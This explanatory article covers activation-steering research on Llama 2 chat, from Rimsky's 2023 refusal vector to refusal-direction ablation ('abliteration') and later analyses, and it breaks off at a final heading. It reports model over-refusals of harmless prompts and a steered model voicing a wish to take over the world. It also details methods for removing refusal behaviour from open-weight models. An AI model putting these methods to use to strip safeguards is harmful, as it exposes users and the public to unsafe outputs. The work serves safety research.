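# Nina Rimsky's activation-steering red-teaming of Llama 2 chat

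## Refusal training, model activations and the aim of the 2023 post

Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, posted "Red-teaming language models via activation engineering", a research post on AI safety, on 26 August 2023. It concerns Llama 2 chat, a conversational language model that Meta had released the month before and trained to decline some requests. Rimsky altered the numbers the model computes internally while it was writing an answer, and it then answered questions it normally declines. She proposed using such interventions to test how robust a model's safety training is.

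Rimsky wrote the post while in the summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, in which people new to AI safety research work under a mentor. Her mentor was Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. She used the smallest chat model in the Llama 2 family, which has 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public and anyone can run and alter it. Her method needs that access because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users change what happens inside the model.

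Red-teaming, a term from computer security, means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page defines activation engineering as directly manipulating activation vectors inside a trained model. The page contrasts this with training the model further or rewording the prompt, which are more familiar ways to change a model's behavior.

### Activations and the residual stream

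A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's parameters are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ with every prompt.

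Llama 2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter version). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it.

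Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. For any one token, the stream after layer *l* is a plain sum:

$$x_l = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_l$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's initial vector and each $o$ is the output of one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

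Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that output remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. An experimenter who adds a vector at layer 12 is doing what the model's own components do, and layers 13 to 32 will process her vector along with everything else. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, adjusting the parameters to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual numbers in a vector therefore need not mean anything by themselves, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns of proportions across all the numbers.

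Elhage's team worked out these ideas on toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, and they ignored the rescaling that real models apply before each layer reads the stream. But the additive structure is part of the architecture, whatever the model's size. Interpretability researchers still start from it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, also treats the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to.

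### How Meta trained the model to refuse

A model that has only had its first training, on large amounts of text, continues whatever text it is given. It learns to refuse some requests in a later round of training called safety fine-tuning, which often uses human preference ratings. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, describes this process in unusual detail.

Meta's annotators began by writing adversarial prompts, which they thought might draw an unsafe answer. Their instructions combined risky topics (crime, hateful or harmful activities, unqualified medical, legal or financial advice) with tactics such as false premises, misspelling, metaphor and role play. For each prompt, the annotator also wrote the answer the model should have given. In one published example, the user asks for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the annotator responded with a refusal and an offer of constructive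 feedback. The chat model learned to imitate these demonstrations so quickly that Meta's team moved on to preference ratings after a few thousand of them.

At that stage an annotator wrote an adversarial prompt, compared the model's responses and chose the safest. Meta used the choices to train a safety reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training minimised

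$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The resulting scores were reliable in clear cases and weak in close ones. On held-out safety comparisons the reward model agreed with the annotators 94.3% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, and 55.3% of the time, little better than a coin toss, when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure.

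Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and Meta again used the annotators' adversarial prompts. Finally, Meta had the model answer such prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible. It kept only the answers that the reward model preferred, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests. It did so for about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but much more often for 210 harmless prompts that Meta's team had chosen because they look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. *Llama 2* reports that the model had trouble telling safe prompts from unsafe ones when they contained words that often occur in unsafe text. So at least some of its refusals depended more on wording than on what the user wanted.

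### What a search over prompts can miss

Meta also had more than 350 people red-team the model, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, and used their findings in further training. It tracked progress by counting the prompts that drew a violating answer, per person per hour. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so a tester still found a new failure roughly every two and a quarter hours.

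Further rounds might have pushed the rate lower, but they could not have shown that it had reached zero. A single working prompt proves that a weakness exists, and it could come after a thousand that failed. Testers cannot try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>90</sup> different sequences of twenty tokens. If they draw 2,000 prompts at random from some pool and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 0.15% of the prompts in that pool. That limit does not apply to a user who wants a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safety training, because such a user does not choose prompts at random and may look outside the pool. Meta's own evaluation used roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and *Llama 2* warns that the limits of the prompt set and the raters' subjective judgements affect the results.

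One response is to search faster. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues, argues that writing test cases by hand is expensive, which limits their number and diversity. The researchers had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to flag offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. This method tests far more cases than any team of annotators could, but it finds only the failures that the generated questions elicit and the classifier recognises. DeepMind (2022), where the work was done, presented red-teaming as one tool among many.

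Another response is to leave the prompt alone and intervene inside the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues in general terms that changing a model's internals can point to failures that tests on inputs miss. In August 2023 this idea was much less developed, but a tool for trying it with few resources had just appeared.

### Steering vectors before the post

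Rimsky used steering vectors, which an experimenter adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Earlier researchers had found such vectors by numerical optimisation, with a separate search for each one. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that simple subtraction could find them too. They worked with GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream.

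Their method uses two short prompts that stand for opposite properties, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs the model on each, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and subtracts one record from the other. She then runs the model on the text she cares about, pauses at the same layer, adds the difference multiplied by some number, and lets the computation carry on:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

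The multiplier $c$ sets the vector's strength, and a negative value reverses its effect. When Turner's team gave GPT-2-XL the opening "I hate you because", the model normally continued with an insult. When they added the Love-minus-Hate vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Single completions like this are easy to cherry-pick, so the measured results are stronger evidence. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues generated 200 continuations of a neutral opening for each layer at which they could add a wedding vector. At the best layer, the sixth, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. The same kind of vector barely changed the model's performance on a general-knowledge test of nearly 30,000 items, which suggests that it changed the topic without doing much damage to the model's other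 abilities. The method did not always work. Turner and colleagues searched by hand for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French, and adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" had little effect.

A vector from one pair of prompts also picks up whatever else happens to distinguish those two prompts. Rimsky's work that summer dealt with this by averaging. In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, which she posted on 28 July 2023, she studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Her material was a set of contrast pairs, each made of two texts that differ mainly in the behaviour under study. In these pairs a fictional user states an opinion and asks a multiple-choice question about it. One text ends with the answer that agrees with the user and the other with the answer that disagrees. Rimsky recorded the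 residual stream at the final token of each text, subtracted, and took the mean over 5,000 pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i^{\text{agree}} - a_i^{\text{disagree}}\big)$$

Whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out, and the quirks of particular questions tend to cancel across pairs. She later developed the technique with others into a general method. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) give this reduction in noise as its main advantage over using a single pair, which they say does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. The criticism comes partly from Turner, who invented the single-pair method and co-wrote the paper.

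Rimsky first applied her vector to the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety fine-tuning, and asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Adding the vector made the answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. With the vector added, the model said that a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building would kill you if it hit you; with the vector subtracted, it said you would be fine. Rimsky had built the vector only from questions of opinion, so she took its effect on questions of fact as a sign that sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts have a common cause. Another possible explanation is that the vector encoded a breezy, confident tone as well as sycophancy, since several of the published answers with the vector added begin "The answer is, of course".

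In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, posted on 9 August, Rimsky moved to Llama 2 chat and added the vector at every token the model generated. When told that people should eat only dessert for all meals, the unsteered model warned about sugar and weight gain, while the model with the vector added called the plan a great idea. At large multipliers, the model was more likely to repeat words and make grammatical mistakes, and subtracting the vector sometimes made it disagree with true statements.

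Steering towards sycophancy also made the chat model more willing to give opinions on subjective questions that it would otherwise have declined to answer. Meta's fine-tuning had taught the model to decline them, and a vector meant for a different purpose weakened that behaviour. One reader of the August post doubted that steering had achieved anything ordinary training could not, guessing that Meta had never tried to train against obvious sycophancy. That objection does not apply to refusal, for which Meta had used adversarial prompts, a separate reward model and months of red-teaming.

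Seventeen days later, Rimsky turned to refusal and proposed that testers perturb a model's activations directly instead of searching for prompts that make it fail. She argued that if a small perturbation easily triggers an unwanted behaviour, testers should treat this as a warning that the behaviour could also appear in ordinary use.

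## How the refusal vector was built and what subtracting it did

To compute a refusal vector, Rimsky needed many questions, each with one answer that refused and one that complied. She wrote a few by hand and had Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 generate more in the same style. This was mostly easy, even for answers the models are supposed to withhold, though it sometimes took careful prompting.

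One question asks how to get extra people into a hotel room without paying for them. The refusing answer contains an apology and describes this as dishonest, while the complying answer gives a tip. Many other questions concern controversial topics or matters of opinion. The set therefore includes both refusals to help with something wrong and refusals to take a view.

### From answers to a vector

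A script turned each question into a multiple-choice item with a refusing answer and a complying answer, each labeled with a letter. The two texts in a contrast pair contain the same question and options and differ only in their last token, the letter of the chosen answer. Rimsky recorded the residual stream at that letter.

She had explained this choice in an earlier post, *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* (2023). The text doesn't show which answer the model has given until the letter appears, so the relevant information is concentrated in that one token. Rimsky also found that when she supplied a question with an answer already chosen and let Llama 2 chat continue, it usually gave reasons for that answer, even where it would normally have disagreed. The activations at the letter therefore come from a model that is about to justify either refusing the request or going along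 with it.

The activations for the letters A and B differ from the first layer onwards, so if the refusing answer were always labelled B, the vector would partly encode the difference between the two letters. Rimsky's method for building such datasets avoids this by randomising which letter goes with which answer.

The rest is the averaging that Rimsky had already used for sycophancy, with refusing and complying answers in place of agreeing and disagreeing ones. Panickssery and colleagues write it, for any behaviour and layer, as

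$$v_{MD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\big]$$

where *MD* stands for mean difference and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of contrast pairs. Each pair has a question with its options, $p$, the letter of the refusing answer, $c_p$, and the letter of the complying answer, $c_n$. The term $a_L$ is the activation vector at layer $L$, read at the letter. The calculation involves no training, and on one graphics processor it took the team about five minutes per behaviour.

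The experimenter then applies the vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt, with a negative multiplier to subtract it.

### A worked example

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that in the first contrast pair the refusing text gives (3, 1) and the complying text gives (1, 1), and that in the second pair they give (4, 2) and (0, 2). The differences are (2, 0) and (4, 0), so the vector is

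$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2,0) + (4,0)\big] = (3,0)$$

The second number varies from question to question but is the same for both texts in a pair, so it drops out.

Now suppose the model is writing an answer, and its activations at the chosen layer are (2, 5). Subtracting the vector gives

$$(2,5) - (3,0) = (-1,5)$$

The first number has moved from the refusing side to the complying side, and the second has not changed.

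The new value of −1 is also below the first numbers of both complying examples, 1 and 0. Subtraction shifts every token's activations by the same amount, whatever their starting values, whereas directional ablation, a later method, would set the first number to zero. Subtraction can therefore push activations into a range that ordinary text never produces, and a multiplier of −2 would push them further, to (−4, 5). This is probably one reason strong steering tends to garble a model's writing.

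### Where refusal shows up in the model

Before steering, Rimsky checked whether the model's activations differed between refusing and complying answers. She plotted them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a flat page and tries to keep close neighbours together. The two kinds of answer formed separate groups from around layer 10 of 32. Her sycophancy examples had separated around layer 14, and she suggested that refusal might be a simpler or shallower concept.

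The evidence for that comparison is thin. Her earlier post on the sycophancy data put the separation at around layers 10 to 15, which overlaps with the refusal result. Refusal could also separate earlier simply because it is easier to recognise. The wording of an option that begins "I cannot" is enough to identify it as a refusal, but recognising a sycophantic option requires comparing it with what the user has said about themselves.

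There is stronger evidence for the separation itself. Panickssery and colleagues plotted their own refusal data using principal component analysis, which projects the points onto a plane without the warping that t-SNE introduces. They saw no grouping by behaviour at layer 9 and clear grouping at layer 10. Adding or subtracting a single vector could exploit the kind of separation that shows up in such a projection.

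Rimsky then subtracted the vector at various layers and found the effect most noticeable at layers 10 to 20. She tested these layers with a range of multipliers on questions that the model would usually decline.

### What the steered model answered

The post's main examples come from layer 12. When asked whether it likes eating cereal, the unsteered model replied that an AI assistant has no taste buds or personal preferences. With the vector subtracted, it replied that it loves cereal and eats it every morning. The steered model also answered that it was conscious and felt sadness. When asked how to invest an income, it recommended a diversified portfolio, whereas the unsteered model stressed that the decision was personal and advised seeing a professional.

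On political questions, subtracting the vector removed the refusal without bringing out a partisan view. The unsteered model said it could not take sides on the Democratic Party. The steered model claimed to have "a lot of opinions" but gave only a bland description of a party that promotes citizens' rights, and it described the Republican Party in much the same terms. By subtracting the vector at other layers, Rimsky got the model to list stereotypes about Italians and about women, which it usually refuses to do.

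Some of the steered answers make little sense. The model said it would be eating its cereal "with a spoon and a bowl", and in its answer about sadness it promised to remain "a helpful and sad assistant". When Rimsky asked whether it liked power, it replied that it was programmed to provide power to users.

These examples show that subtracting one vector at one layer can change how Llama 2 chat answers questions it normally sidesteps. Rimsky selected the examples and reported no success rate, so they don't show how often the subtraction has this effect. She also reported no comparison with a random vector of the same length, which would show whether any sufficiently large disturbance makes the model drop its disclaimers.

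The questions are mostly about opinions, feelings and small talk. The investment question and the stereotypes come closest to the risky topics that Meta's annotators worked on, but both are much milder than the most dangerous of those topics. A model that stops denying that it likes cereal might still refuse to help with a crime.

### Reading the vector in ordinary text

Rimsky also used the vector to measure activations without changing them, by taking its dot product with a token's activations. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. A positive value means that the token's activations lean towards the refusing side. In the worked example, the dot product of (2, 5) with the vector (3, 0) is 6, and after the subtraction it is −3.

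When she calculated this for each token of the model's answers, the values were positive for phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot provide instructions" and negative for phrases such as "examples of". The vector thus aligned with refusing language in ordinary prose, even though she had computed it from single letters in multiple-choice questions.

The refusal vector may line up with the language of refusal more than with the decision to refuse. Panickssery and colleagues show a similar reading of an answer in which the model declines to break into a friend's Instagram account. The words "I cannot help" have a positive component along the vector, but the words that name the forbidden act, later in the same sentence, have a negative one. If the vector captured a settled decision to refuse, the component would probably stay positive throughout, so the change of sign suggests that it depends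 at least partly on local wording.

### Why "I want to take over the world" need not reveal a goal

Rimsky also asked the model whether it wanted to take over the world. Without steering, it answered that it had no such desire, but with the vector subtracted, it answered "I want to take over the world!" and offered to do so together with the user. Another answer described power as "a natural and rightful goal" for the model. Rimsky also suggests, while labeling the idea as more speculative, that similar interventions could expose hidden goals in a model, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off.

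A simpler explanation for these answers is that subtracting the vector may just favour saying yes, because in the contrast pairs the alternative to declining is going along with the question. The steered model said yes to questions about breakfast cereal as well as sadness and consciousness. Llama 2 does not eat breakfast, so a yes from the steered model is not good evidence that the original model had been concealing something.

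Rimsky had already reported a similar side effect in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, where her sycophancy vector made models more likely to agree with neutral statements and to pick A over B when neither option was sycophantic.

Reversing the question could test the simpler explanation. When asked whether it wants humans to stay in charge, the steered model should answer no if subtracting the vector exposes a wish for power, but yes again if the subtraction favours agreement. The examples in the post include no reversed questions.

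The idea came up again in the comments on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024), a post by Turner about the general method. A commenter wondered whether a model that hides its real aims might confess if steered towards an answer it normally avoids, then asked whether you could learn the same thing by writing that answer into the prompt and letting the model continue. A reply compared steering to changing a person's mood, which changes how they use their existing abilities, but conceded that the comparison might not be accurate. If it is accurate, making the model more agreeable would be enough to produce the answer about taking over the world.

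### Measuring the effect

Panickssery and colleagues later supplied numbers that the post lacked. They computed a refusal vector from 408 contrast pairs generated with GPT-4 and applied it at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. They tested it on 50 further questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the refusing option. In the free-form format, the model wrote its own answer without the options, and GPT-4 scored it from 0 for full compliance to 10 for outright refusal.

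| Multiplier | Probability of the refusing choice | Refusal score of free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.42 | 4.60 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 4.62 |
| +1 | 0.89 | 4.62 |

Subtracting the refusal vector cut the probability that the model chose the refusing option by 0.32, but lowered the score for its free-form answers by only 0.02 on a ten-point scale.

In the same experiment, GPT-4's free-form score for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, rose from 2.30 at a multiplier of −1 to 4.70 at +1, so its scoring can detect the effect of steering on some behaviors. It may be less sensitive to refusal. The team also fine-tuned one copy of the model to choose the refusing option and another to choose the complying one. Each copy then chose as intended on every test question, but their free-form refusal scores, 5.34 and 4.34, were only a point apart. Either training on multiple-choice refusals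 barely carries over to written answers, or GPT-4's scores do not track refusal well. The flat scores in the table therefore suggest that the vector may have little effect on free text, but they don't prove that it has none.

The paper does include a free-form example in which the refusal vector appears to work, at twice the strength used in the scored test. With a multiplier of 2, the model answered a question about its favourite planet by saying it had no personal preferences. With a multiplier of −2, it called itself a space enthusiast and chose Earth. Like the cereal example, this is one selected answer to a question about preferences. Larger multipliers were not a good option because both GPT-4 and human readers found that they made the writing worse.

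Other researchers have accepted the negative result. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which Rimsky co-authored, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) say that the vector changed refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in long-form text. An earlier post on the same project, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), also describes it as ineffective at bypassing refusal in open-ended answers. This is compatible with Rimsky's 2023 examples, since a vector could remove disclaimers about cereal and planets while leaving refusals of harmful requests largely intact.

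Even the multiple-choice result is an average, so it can hide questions on which steering failed. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 40 other datasets on Llama 2 7B chat and a second model, and measured the effect on each question separately. In every dataset, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and in several datasets it did so on almost half. The effect also depended on which letter stood for the intended behaviour, although the team had balanced the letters when computing the vectors. In datasets with Yes and No answers, the models were generally easier to steer towards Yes, which fits the suspicion that a steering vector can pick up agreement along with the intended behaviour.

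In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting the vector lowered the probability of the refusing choice more than a written instruction never to refuse. The instruction lowered it from 0.78 to 0.74, subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and the two together lowered it to 0.41. The team tried only a few instructions, and a better one might have lowered it further.

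Subtracting the vector also left the 13-billion-parameter model's general knowledge intact. On a sample of exam-style questions from 57 subjects, the model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.64 with the vector subtracted. Adding the vector lowered the average to 0.59.

The team also computed vectors from the base Llama 2 model and applied them to the chat model. These vectors still had a substantial effect across the behaviours the team studied, especially between layers 10 and 15, so part of what they capture seems to exist before safety fine-tuning.

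### Larger models

Rimsky's post covered only the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the refusal experiment on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions, trying every layer in each. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, which in the smallest model is around layer 13. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it at all three sizes. The researchers suggest that safety fine-tuning has already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal, so steering can reduce refusal more than it can increase it.

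The effect shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the largest effect at any layer and $x$ is the number of parameters, evidently in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. With three adjustable constants and only three models, the close fit says little about whether the true relationship is exponential, or about models larger than 70 billion.

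Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect. They tested only multiple-choice answers, so their results do not show whether steering affects free-form refusals in the larger models. They also leave stronger vectors, and vectors applied at several layers at once, for future work, so the larger models may just need stronger steering.

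## From the 2023 vector to a single refusal direction

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso, two researchers Rimsky mentored, wanted to find out which parts of Llama 2 chat turn a harmful request into a refusal. They looked at the requests, whereas Rimsky had computed her refusal vector from answers. They published their first experiments in December 2023.

Each of their prompts asked the model how to make something. In 16, the object was dangerous, and in another 16 it was harmless, such as a pie or a teddy bear. Only the object changed, so any difference in the activations had to come from the object and how the model processed it.

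Arditi and Obeso used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request and saved its activations, then ran it on a harmless request and replaced some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model then refused, the inserted activations were sufficient to cause a refusal. They measured refusal by comparing the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of its answer.

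Replacing early activations at the object itself swapped one object for the other. Replacing activations in layers 5 to 15 at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn had a less expected effect. This token is a square bracket, which has nothing to do with the request, but when Arditi and Obeso replaced its activations at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie and grouped pies with harmful and illegal items. It still identified the request as being about a pie, so the patch had changed only how it treated the request.

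They traced most of this effect to attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. The 7-billion-parameter model has 1,024 of them. Replacing the output of six heads, all in layers 5 to 10, made the model offer a pie recipe with a warning against illegal ingredients, and doubling their contribution made it refuse outright. These six heads were therefore enough to produce a refusal, though the experiment did not rule out that other heads could produce one without them.

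For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso also subtracted its average output on harmless requests from its average output on harmful ones. The six results pointed in similar directions, so Arditi and Obeso averaged them into one. Adding this direction made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it made the model answer a request it had refused. These were single examples, but they suggested that a direction might be easier to work with than a list of heads.

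### Requests instead of answers

The two researchers continued the project in 2024 with a larger team that included Rimsky. They now hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate signal, and that the model refuses when this signal is present. If so, removing the signal should prevent refusals and adding it should cause them. Arditi and colleagues credit Rimsky with first proposing to extract a linear refusal direction, but they changed both the contrast used to extract it and how they applied it.

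Her contrast pairs held the question fixed and varied the answer. The 2024 method compares a set $H$ of harmful requests with a set $S$ of harmless ones, and the requests do not have to match one another:

$$d = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p), \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of $d$ gives $r$ a length of one. The term $x(p)$ is the residual stream at one layer, read at the end of the prompt $p$, before the model has written anything. The direction therefore reflects how the model processes a request it is about to refuse, whereas Rimsky's vector reflects how it processes a refusal that someone else has put in the text. The calculation gives a different direction at each layer, and the team chose the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

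### Removing a component instead of subtracting a vector

The other change was directional ablation, which removes whatever part of an activation vector lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

The dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how far the activations extend along $r$, and the formula subtracts that amount. In the earlier two-number example, the steering vector was (3, 0), and scaling it to length one gives $r = (1, 0)$. Activations of (2, 5) have a dot product of 2 with $r$, so ablation turns them into (0, 5).

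Activations of (0, 5) have no component along the refusal direction, so ablation leaves them unchanged, whereas subtracting the original vector would move them to (−3, 5). This is a reason to expect ablation to do less damage when the model is answering a harmless request.

Arditi and colleagues also ablated the direction at every layer and every token. When an experimenter subtracts a vector only at layer 12, later layers can write the same signal back into the residual stream. Ablation at every layer removes it each time. Someone with access to the parameters can make this permanent by editing them so that no part of the model writes along the direction, an edit now known as abliteration.

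Ablation sets the refusal component to zero, but zero may not be the right value for "no refusal". In the worked example, the two complying texts had first numbers of 1 and 0, so the average without refusal was 0.5. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, propose setting the component to this average, which would turn (2, 5) into (0.5, 5). Of the ten models they tested, the correction mattered most in one that was recurrent rather than a transformer, where plain ablation produced random characters and the corrected version produced readable answers. They found ablation much less disruptive in Llama 2.

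### What the 2024 experiments found

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested it on 100 other requests of each kind. Removing the direction suppressed refusals of the harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that this would be unethical.

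The team checked the answers for stock refusal phrases and used a classifier to judge whether they were harmful. Both checks matter because an answer can contain no apology and still be useless. The answers were free-form, the format in which Rimsky's refusal vector had barely changed the measured scores.

Ablation did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores barely changed on MMLU (general exam questions), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics), but fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

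These results support the claim that changing one direction changes whether the models refuse, but they do not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" for convenience and allow that it may represent harm, danger or something with no simple description. The experiments also could not rule out that other directions would have worked, because taking the difference between two averages yields only one candidate at each place where the experimenter reads the activations.

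### Searching for other directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used numerical optimisation to look for other refusal directions. They adjusted a random vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left ordinary answers unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

This search also helps explain the lower TruthfulQA scores. In the seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, removing the direction found by averaging lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, often more than in the 2024 experiments. Removing the optimised direction instead made the drop 40% smaller on average. Part of the drop therefore comes from removing other information that the averaged direction carries, which isn't necessary to stop a model from refusing.

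Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe such a region as a cone:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are at right angles to one another, and the cone contains every mixture of them with no negative weights. If the vectors are north and east, for example, the cone contains every compass bearing between them. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, ablating each one and measuring the attack success rate. This is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Performance fell more steeply in smaller models, which have fewer numbers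 in the residual stream and so less room for separate directions.

A simple invented example shows how several directions can exist while one is enough for control. Suppose a model refuses whenever three internal numbers add up to more than 2, and a harmful request sets each of them to 1. The total is 3, so the model refuses. Ablating any one of the numbers brings the total down to 2, and the model answers. Mixtures work too. If $r = (r_1, r_2, r_3)$ has length one and no negative entries, the total after ablation is

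$$3 - (r_1 + r_2 + r_3)^2$$

The entries of such a vector always add up to at least 1, so the total is never more than 2. Every direction in this three-dimensional cone stops the refusal, although all three numbers contribute to it. A direction that gives the first and second numbers weights of opposite sign removes nothing here because their contributions cancel. An experimenter who tested only one direction from the cone would see the refusal stop and could easily conclude that it was the only direction that worked.

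Real models are harder to analyse because their layers transform the activations non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found an optimised direction at right angles to the averaged one and removed each in turn. Removing either also weakened the other in later layers, so two directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing one doesn't change how strongly the activations align with the other at any layer.

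Several directions passed this test and worked far better than random ones, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together worked better than removing the averaged direction. This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one process. The number of processes is unclear because the team optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

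### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and Obeso's pie experiment suggested that a model represents what a request is about separately from whether it is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, further distinguish judging a request harmful from refusing it.

Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the marker that closes the user's turn. The informative cases were harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. For accepted harmful requests, they found that the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, while the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations thus seem to shift from representing whether the request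 is harmful to representing whether the model will refuse it over the few tokens of the closing marker, where Arditi and Obeso had found their unexpected signal. Leaving those tokens out of the prompt made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

Steering along either direction could make Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao's team added a question to each harmless request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which the team takes as evidence that the model still judged the request harmless.

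The second result is less clear than the first, because "No" is also a word of refusal. Steering towards refusal might make the model say "No" regardless of how it had assessed the request. In the comments on an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader raised the related problem that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing the words that models use to refuse. The experiment still separates the two directions, since they have opposite effects on the same question, but it is weaker evidence of how the model assesses the request when steered towards refusal.

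*HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and describes a fine-tuning method that ties them together to make models safer. In Zhao's terms, the 2024 direction probably has more to do with refusing than with recognising harm, because Arditi's team read it at the end of the prompt. Reading the activations a few tokens earlier gives a different direction for the same harmful and harmless requests, so the contrast between the requests does not by itself determine what the direction represents.

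### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

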